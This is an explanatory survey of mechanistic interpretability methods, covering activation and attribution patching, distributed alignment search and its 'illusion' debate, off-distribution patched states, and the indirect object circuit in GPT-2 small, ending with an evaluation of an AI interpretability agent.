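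Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. To test the effect of this, Zhang and Nanda restored each layer separately and summed the effects over the same windows. With the original noise corruption and probability metric, restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects did, depending on the window size. The layers in a window may do something together that none of them does alone, so the result describes the window rather than the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the original peak is an illusion, but its sharpness depended on the method, which weakens the case for a precise location.

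Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where tracing shows the largest effect barely predicts where an edit works. If tracing locates a stored fact, that layer should be a good place to edit it.

One reply is that tracing tests which existing states are enough to restore the answer, while editing tests which weights can be changed to produce a new one. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". An edit at layer 12 that adds 8 to the logit of "Rome" could change the answer even if layer 12 had contributed nothing to the original one, so its success wouldn't show that layer 12 had stored the fact.

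The reply seems right, but it also weakens the original case for tracing. If an edit can succeed somewhere other than where a model retrieves a fact, a successful edit at the traced layer is little evidence that tracing found the right place. That leaves only the patching experiments to support the tracing results, and those experiments are sensitive to the choices just described.

### Estimating patches with gradients

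Patching takes one run for every state, prompt and direction. That is manageable for the heads of GPT-2 small, but much less so for its neurons or for a larger model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the procedure that networks use in training to calculate gradients. If a is a state in the corrupted run, a′ its clean value, and M the metric, the estimate is

estimated effect = gradient of M at a · (a′ − a)

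This assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Softmax often violates this assumption. Suppose the copying head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and restoring the relay's signal moves the score of "Mary" from 6 below that of "John" to 6 above. The weight on "Mary" rises from 0.002 to 0.998. But at the starting point, the weight hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.03.

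*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with real patches in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. It was 18% for indirect object identification in GPT-2. In that task, a head that detects repeated tokens ranked 27th by estimated effect but 7th by true effect, which was more than four times the estimate.

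They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Correcting only for the curvature of the patched component made the estimates worse. They instead add a term, calculated through the whole network, for how the gradient changes along the direction of the patch. For larger patches, they split the change into several steps and recalculate at each one.

In the copying head, adding this term in one step raises the estimate from 0.03 to only 0.21. With five steps it reaches 0.99, almost the true value. Five steps also worked better than one in real models on indirect object identification. In GPT-2, a single correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and five steps reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. The method helped least with factual recall, where errors of 32% to 64% remained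 even after five steps.

A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also suggests that the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had an error that large. It is reasonable to screen with gradients, correct the suspicious estimates and patch the components that the conclusion depends on. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the patching result, and patching does not detect whatever the two prompts share.

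### Whether the results carry over to other models

Researchers have also used the logit lens and patching to design methods for steering models. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three of these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The methods' developers had reported results for only a few models.

DoLa, a method based on the logit lens, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the final prediction with the lens reading at an earlier layer and favours the tokens whose probability has risen most. On a test of truthfulness, it raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32% and Pythia 6.9B's from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight models improved on this measure, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually over the layers. But in the lens readings that Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues examined,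 the right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing them with an earlier layer did little to help choose between them.

The other two methods, task vectors and function vectors, use patching to replace worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals. A task vector is the model's state at one layer after it has read the examples. The researcher copies it into a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of heads chosen by patching. The researcher adds it to the model's state instead of replacing the state.

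Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the same model's accuracy with five examples. Task vectors did so in 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so in 20% with default settings and in 52% after a search for the best settings.

These results count against assuming that a mechanism found in one model is equally concentrated in others. In GPT-J, function vectors improved little beyond about ten heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capitals didn't work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. The original patching measurements could still be right, because a head can matter for a task even if adding its average output at some layer fails to reproduce the behaviour.

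## When patching puts the model in states it would not reach

A patched run can put the model in an off-distribution state by combining values that the model would never produce together on its own. The change in output may then come from components that play no part in the task.

Suppose two coordinates of a state always stay within a disc of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second coordinate from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use this case to show that copying single coordinates must leave the disc for some pairs of prompts. They prove that the only convex shape this copying never leaves is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because there any value of one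 coordinate can occur with any value of the others.

A later unit might fire only when the two coordinates sum to more than 1.5. The sum never exceeds about 1.41 inside the disc, so the unit does not fire on any natural state. It does fire at the patched state (1, 1), where the sum is 2. If the unit raises the score of "Mary", the patch will seem to show that the second coordinate carries evidence for "Mary", although the unit never contributes to an answer on ordinary text.

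### How far patched states lie from natural ones

Grant and colleagues measured the problem for three kinds of intervention:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned features, and its reconstruction replaces the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of a state to copy. It rotates the coordinates, copies some of the rotated ones from another run, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the model answers as a proposed algorithm would after the same swap.

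They tested the first two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a variant of DAS on another Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance you would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the patched states were further from natural states than a second set of natural states was. The models, layers and tasks differed, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence doesn't make the methods' findings wrong.

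### Harmless and harmful divergence

If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and a patch adds a vector v with W · v = 0, then W · (h + v) = W · h and nothing later changes. Grant and colleagues consider such a divergence harmless to most claims. The same holds if later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, and a patch changes it from 3 to 1 in a context where 1 never occurs. But a divergence that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter a layer in between, which matters for claims about that layer.

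Their main harmful example is a small network with four inputs and three ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums. A positive total score means class A. Adding the mean difference between the classes makes the network classify both class B states as class A, as intended. But for one of them, the whole score comes from a unit that outputs zero on every natural state.

When they move that patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, the unit switches off and the score drops to 0. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the flip. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the new point may also be a state the network would not reach naturally. It is the average of two natural A states, yet the network doesn't classify it as A.

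A patch can also look successful only because the researcher tested too few contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the answer after patching depends on a context value. The patched network answers A, as intended, when the value is below 0.75, but it answers C when the value is between 0.75 and 1, a range in which the unpatched network never answers C.

Another example has the output a − b + (c + d)/2, where a and b are always equal on natural inputs, so only c and d determine the output. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only b from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), a state that no natural input produces, and changes the output to −1, the same as in the second run.

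Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but approximate cancellation is easier to find. In GELU-4L, later heads typically erase about 91% of one early head's output. If a researcher changed that output only on its direct path to the end, the later heads would still erase the old output, so the final state would change about eleven times as much as it does when they can respond to the change.

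### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each patched state ĥ, they collect natural states in which the proposed algorithm's variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce. The average of these, h*, serves as a target:

loss = DAS loss + ε · (½ |ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*))

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the distance from natural states without lowering accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, a modified term used without the DAS loss reduced the distance along the two relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 alignments, distance during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy after transfer.

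The method averages natural examples that have the right combination of values, so it can't be used for a combination that never occurs naturally. Such examples were scarce in the large model's dataset, and Grant and colleagues had to generate extra prompts. They also have no reliable way to tell harmless divergence from harmful divergence, and the loss penalises both. The evidence for better transfer comes only from small artificial tasks.

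### A direction that works when the whole state does not

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a case in which a learned direction has the expected effect through a component that the task doesn't use. A toy model shows how. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and it should output x. An MLP inside it has a state with two coordinates. The first equals x, but nothing later reads it. The second would affect the output, but is always 0. The real signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream:

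output = x + 2 · (second coordinate)

Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from a run with x = 1, where the MLP state is (1, 0), into a run with x = −1, where it is (−1, 0). The two states differ by √2 along that direction, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1). The state becomes (0, 1) and the output changes from −1 to 1.

| What the patch copies | Patched MLP state | Output |
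|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Whole MLP state | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −3 |

The diagonal patch reproduces the other run's answer, even though copying the whole MLP state does not change the answer. The patch takes the difference between the runs in the disconnected first coordinate and writes part of it into the dormant second coordinate, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

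They then looked for it in GPT-2 small by training DAS to find a single direction carrying the relay heads' place signal at the final token. They did this in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) and among the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP, which earlier research had not included in the circuit.

The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, and how often the other name's logit ended up higher than the correct name's. A reduction of more than 100% means that the other name now has the higher logit on average.

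| What the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Prompts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that the copying heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

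The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot affect the output on its own is removed. Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when the corresponding part is removed. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

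Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, so its output matrix can write in almost any direction of the stream, and many hidden directions have no effect on the matrix's output. The first property provides the dormant part, and the second provides the disconnected part. They recommend searching the residual stream instead, because no signal can bypass it.

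They found the same pattern, but stronger, in factual recall. For each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, they trained a direction to change the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but copying the whole MLP state had almost no effect. They also proved that for every such patch, some edit to the MLP's weights gives the same MLP output at that token. Dormant directions may therefore explain how the edits Hase and colleagues studied could work in layers where tracing had found little.

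### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information. (Geiger co-wrote both papers.)

Their technical objection is that removing the part of a direction that the output ignores can make a correct direction look illusory. They use a version of the toy model in which the bypass is a third coordinate of the patched state, so natural states are (x, 0, x) and the correct direction is the third coordinate. The output depends only on 2 · second + third, and most of the correct direction lies outside that combination. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, moving the output from −1 to −0.6.

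This result depends on leaving the shortened vector as it is. If it is rescaled to length 1, like any other patching direction, it moves the output all the way to 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss worse, but in their example it removes the loss. The illusory diagonal also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the test can't separate the two directions in this version of the toy example. It does separate them when the bypass lies outside the patched state, as in the GPT-2 experiment. In that experiment, patching the whole MLP state also doesn't have the same effect, which is stronger evidence than the loss after removing a part.

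Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that flips 4.2% of prompts is the result of a failed search rather than a misleading success. In an earlier study of theirs, DAS reached about 85% accuracy on a reasoning task, even in difficult tests. They point out that the logit difference can halve while the answer stays the same, for example if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But accuracy misses partial contributions, and a 46.7% fall in logit difference is large for a single component. The MLP result seems enough to show that the mechanism exists, but it's weaker evidence that researchers using DAS would be fooled, since many would discard a direction with such low accuracy.

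Their objection to the factual recall experiment is more damaging, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction could pass the test by making the model return the answer used in training, which would not show how the model retrieves facts in general. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

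When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect object experiment, the residual stream direction flipped about 70% of answers and the MLP direction flipped 4%, close to the original results. They traced the place signal mainly to the attention in layer 8. A direction learned before layer 8 scored about 11%, one learned in its attention output scored 48%, and one learned after it scored 69%. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified there scored less than 20% together.

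Neither group thinks that GPT-2's MLP carries the place signal in a normal run. They still disagree about what an effect through a dormant direction is evidence of. Such an effect shows that someone can control the model through that direction. But a circuit claim is about what the model does without the intervention, so the MLP direction is misleading as evidence for a circuit.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

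In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the whole stream lowered it by 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the larger drop doesn't mean the direction isolates the place signal more cleanly.

Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. As long as the output responds linearly, copying along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

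effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Over a full set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. So patching one direction raises the output more than copying the whole state does exactly when the other directions together lower it. In the toy model, the two diagonals have effects of 2 and −2, which add up to the whole state's effect of 0.

For a less extreme case, take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and patching only along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because patching along it changes the second coordinate by 0.35, even though the two runs have the same value there.

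DAS tends to find such directions because it usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even beyond the probability that copying the whole state would give. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on up to 90 tasks in 14 models. They first looked at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the prompt. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned with cross-entropy moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did.

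Patching such directions had a larger effect than patching the whole state on almost all tasks just before the output, and at most sites inside the network. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. The CausalGym paper took this as a sign that DAS finds the features with the strongest causal effect, but much of the difference may come from the objective DAS was trained on.

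A direction can be right even if copying it has a larger effect than copying the whole state. In GPT-2, other evidence supports the residual stream direction, including that the relay heads write to it, but its larger effect adds nothing to that evidence. Copying the whole state is also an imperfect reference, since it can mix runs when other positions keep their original states. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at only a review's adjective and verb had about 120% of the effect of switching the whole review.

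### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS rotates a state's coordinates, so it can find a variable only if the model stores it along straight directions. Some variables may not be stored that way, which is a reason to allow curved maps. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof's main further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that for every required output, each layer has some state that produces it.

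Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state, compute the answer that the algorithm requires, and produce a state that leads to that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps. One algorithm for indirect object identification has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. They also aligned it, less accurately, with trained Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, even though these models can't do the task.

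Pythia-410M starts learning the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's.

An algorithm that begins by copying one of the inputs failed to fit a smaller network, staying near 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. But a good fit from a powerful map is only weak evidence that the model uses the algorithm. Restricting the map to rotations avoids this problem but requires an assumption about how the model stores information, and they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. The results do suggest reporting the simplest map that fits. In Pythia-410M, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later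 in training, so the size of map required reflected something the model had learned.

### Detecting the problem in a published result

A reader can first check how far the patched states lie from natural states that have the values the patch is meant to produce. The study should also report how far natural states lie from each other. The choice of distance measure matters. Grant and colleagues suggest fitting a flat surface to the nearest natural states, separating out the part of the patched state that lies off that surface, and adding this part to many other natural states. They call the part harmless if the output barely changes.

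This procedure could fail in the disc example. The natural states span the plane, so a two-dimensional surface contains the patched state (1, 1), even though the patch switches on the silent unit. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural state, which is 0.41, or checking which units are active only after the patch would reveal the problem.

A large distance from natural states is not enough to reject a patching result. In the three-coordinate toy, copying the correct coordinate from x = 1 into x = −1 gives (−1, 0, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the mismatch is harmless because the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate. To interpret such cases, it helps to also patch the whole state and, separately, the part at right angles to the learned direction. If patching the direction has a strong effect, patching the whole state has none, and patching the rest pushes the output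 the other way, the study needs to show that the model uses the direction in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues found that the output of GPT-2's MLP varied only weakly along the place signal on natural prompts, but much more after patching.

The last thing to look for is a test on interventions that were not used in training. For the running prompt, these could use new names, different sentence templates and longer text before the names. New examples of the same kind aren't enough, because Sutter and colleagues got their perfect scores for untrained models on held-out examples. A useful control is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights. If the alignment works equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence that the model learned the algorithm.

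## Combining the three methods: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that change the two names' logits directly, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the names in the prompt. At each step, they used patching to find the heads, then attention patterns and decoded outputs to work out what the heads do.

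The prompts came from 15 templates, filled with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. The patched-in activations came from prompts that used the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name appears twice in these prompts, so they have no single right answer.

### Path patching

To measure how a head h affects a receiver r, such as another head's queries, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

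1. The model reads the three-name prompt, and they store every head's output.
2. The model reads the original prompt, and they store every head's output again.
3. The model rereads the original prompt with h's output from run 1 and every other head held at its output from run 2. They record what r would now receive.
4. The model reads the original prompt once more, with only r's input replaced by the recorded value. It computes everything after r as usual.

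The change in logit difference between runs 2 and 4 measures the effect of the path from h to r. Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks every route through them, but the MLPs between h and r still respond to the change in h. A "direct" effect can therefore pass through several MLPs, and an arrow in the circuit diagram can omit what they compute.

### From the logits back to the names

When the receiver is the final residual stream, only a few late heads have a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowers the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raises it. (The number before the dot is the layer and the one after it is the head, both counted from 0.)

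The three helpful heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. The more they attend to a name, the more their output points along that name's unembedding vector. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and decoded the result. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers. The name movers do the same job as the copying head in the toy circuit.

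The next step was to find out why the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Their values seemed to be used only for copying. Their keys at "Mary" probably contained little about the task, because "Mary" comes so early in the prompt. That left the queries at the final "to", and path patching found four heads that affect them: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These are the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which earlier sections called relay heads.

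The S-inhibition heads mostly read from the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for heads whose output there affects the S-inhibition heads' values. Two attend to the first "John", and two others attend to the token after it, as induction heads do. Patching these earlier heads' outputs to change the place signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them to change the name but not its place had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore supply the place signal, but the source of the name signal is less clear. The S-inhibition heads may copy it from the second "John".

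| Class | Heads | Proposed role on the running prompt | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it | Path patching into induction heads' keys; attention on random tokens |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first | Path patching into S-inhibition heads; attention on random tokens for 0.1 and 3.0 only |
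| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Make the same link through "went" | Path patching into S-inhibition heads; attention and copying on random tokens for 5.5 and 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Path patching into name movers' queries; patches that separate name and place |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output | Path patching to the logits; attention; decoded weights |
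| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" | Path patching to the logits; attention; decoded weights |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers fail | Path patching after removing the name movers |

This adds up to 26 heads. (Wang and colleagues give 28 in the abstract of the conference version.) The evidence is strongest for the heads near the output, where the weights support the proposed role. For the heads that detect the repetition, the evidence consists of patching results and their behavior on random tokens.

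### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit outputs its mean over three-name prompts from the same template. This mean ablation preserves the information those prompts share. Wang and colleagues use F to define three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

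|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that the circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. However, the paper's table of minimality tests lists 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be 74%. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) independently measured 90% on 200 prompts, which is closer to the higher figure.

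**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads K are removed from both:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C

Suppose the model has two identical subcircuits, each of which can do the task alone. A proposed circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that subcircuit, removing K from both the proposed circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model still does the task using the other subcircuit.

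A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The worst subsets mix heads from several classes, so it is hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation:

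|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K

Every head in the circuit passes the minimality test in "Interpretability in the Wild", but a small change is enough to pass. Once the other three induction heads have been removed, removing head 5.5 lowers the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. For backup head 9.0, the largest change the paper lists is a fall from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

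Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and three of the less clear-cut early heads. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, probably because it leaves out the heads that lower the right answer's score. It does much worse on completeness when they remove random subsets or whole classes of heads. Without its name movers, for instance, it has no heads left to copy the answer, while the model still has backups. With greedy search, however, they found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so neither is complete, although the full circuit does better on the easier tests.

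### Backup heads and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching and kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, and did not belong to another class. Four of these behave much like name movers even before the removal. Two others copy both names about equally, and one favours "John". The eight heads are grouped more by their effect after the removal than by a shared behaviour.

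They speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general role. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. On the running prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already occurred, so the head lowers its score too, even though "Mary" is the right answer. Overall, the head improves the model's predictions.

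The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten whose scores fall most when the head attends to it. To test which tokens the head attends to, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence:

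effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. This test still uses the head's real attention weights on the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head attends in a given context. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict precisely when or how much the head suppresses.

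Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair on this task. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the two negative heads, which account for 39% of the repair, lower "Mary" less. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it. Their trigger lies mostly outside the name's unembedding direction, so the logit lens would not show it.

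### What the account leaves out

The circuit contains no MLPs, but removing the MLPs after the first layer makes the model score the wrong name above the right one, with a logit difference of −1.1. It also isn't known how the model encodes the name and position signals. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how induction heads, which normally raise the score of a particular next token, supply a position here. They also didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

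Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address the missing explanation of attention in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions and measure what each earlier component writes along each of them. They then remove the largest contributions until the head's attention to a given position falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the components they find gives a circuit for a single prompt without any patching. On this task, the circuits in GPT-2 small average 85 components, which can include MLPs and embeddings. For 63% of the signals between components, a short description written by a language model passed a statistical test.

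These circuits fall into groups that depend strongly on which name comes first. "When Mary and John …, John gave" and "When John and Mary …, John gave" have the same answer, but the heads receive different signals. An average over templates can therefore merge different ways of solving the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports different circuits for different templates and concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Different circuits alone are weak evidence of different mechanisms, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits for copying, but the differences in the signals are better evidence.

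### Tests on changed prompts

If the model relies on repetition, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one about the gift. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause.

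Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit itself on similar prompts, in which both names occur at least twice. The proposed algorithm drops every repeated name, so it has no name left to output.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | not needed |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

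The published circuit does better than the full model on both new kinds of prompt because of how researchers test it. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads at the second "John" but not at the second "Mary", where the test overwrites their output with averages. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal to avoid "John" but none to avoid "Mary". In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to both repeated names. The researchers had to know which name was wrong to decide which position to keep, so their choice in effect built the answer into the circuit.

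Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary", and another 10 from the third in prompts that have one, brought the circuit's logit difference to almost 80% of the model's. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems right for the list of heads, but not for the algorithm. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still partly unexplained, although head 2.2 seems to favour whichever name came first.

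Another test uses ordinary prompts that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on about 0.9% of prompts. In a test set with 225 such errors, the published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 14.2% of those it got wrong. Overall agreement hides this gap because the model makes so few errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% agreement for the same circuit.

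Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads, each at a particular position, that the circuit had left out and that would make it reproduce the errors. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in the test set, while its agreement on correct answers fell only to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object. In prompts with "gave a bone to", for example, Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read from "bone" with what they would read from "snack". This kind of replacement restored the right answer for 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. In 68 of those 107 cases, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed. So the object can affect which name the model avoids, although the proposed algorithm uses only names.

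Other additions change the name movers' keys at the right name. Patching only those keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside because they expected them to contain little about the task. Setting them aside may be a reasonable simplification when the model succeeds, but it removes the cause of some failures.

### AI agents with the same three tools

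*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can work out what the parts of a known circuit do. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts for a task and studies one component at a time. It can use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. In each round it reads the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and designs new experiments, including its own prompts. After the agent has studied every component, Claude groups them by function.

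The six tasks come from published circuit analyses and include indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M. As judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions. In the baseline, Claude explained each component in a single pass from a fixed set of results.

The agent's explanations often but not consistently matched the published ones. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did no better overall than the single pass. The scoring covers only final answers, so it gives no credit for designing a good experiment or ruling out a wrong hypothesis.

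The published descriptions were also less reliable as an answer key than they seemed. One study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Copy suppression raises a similar problem, because an agent that correctly described what head 10.7 does on ordinary text might not match a description based only on indirect object prompts.

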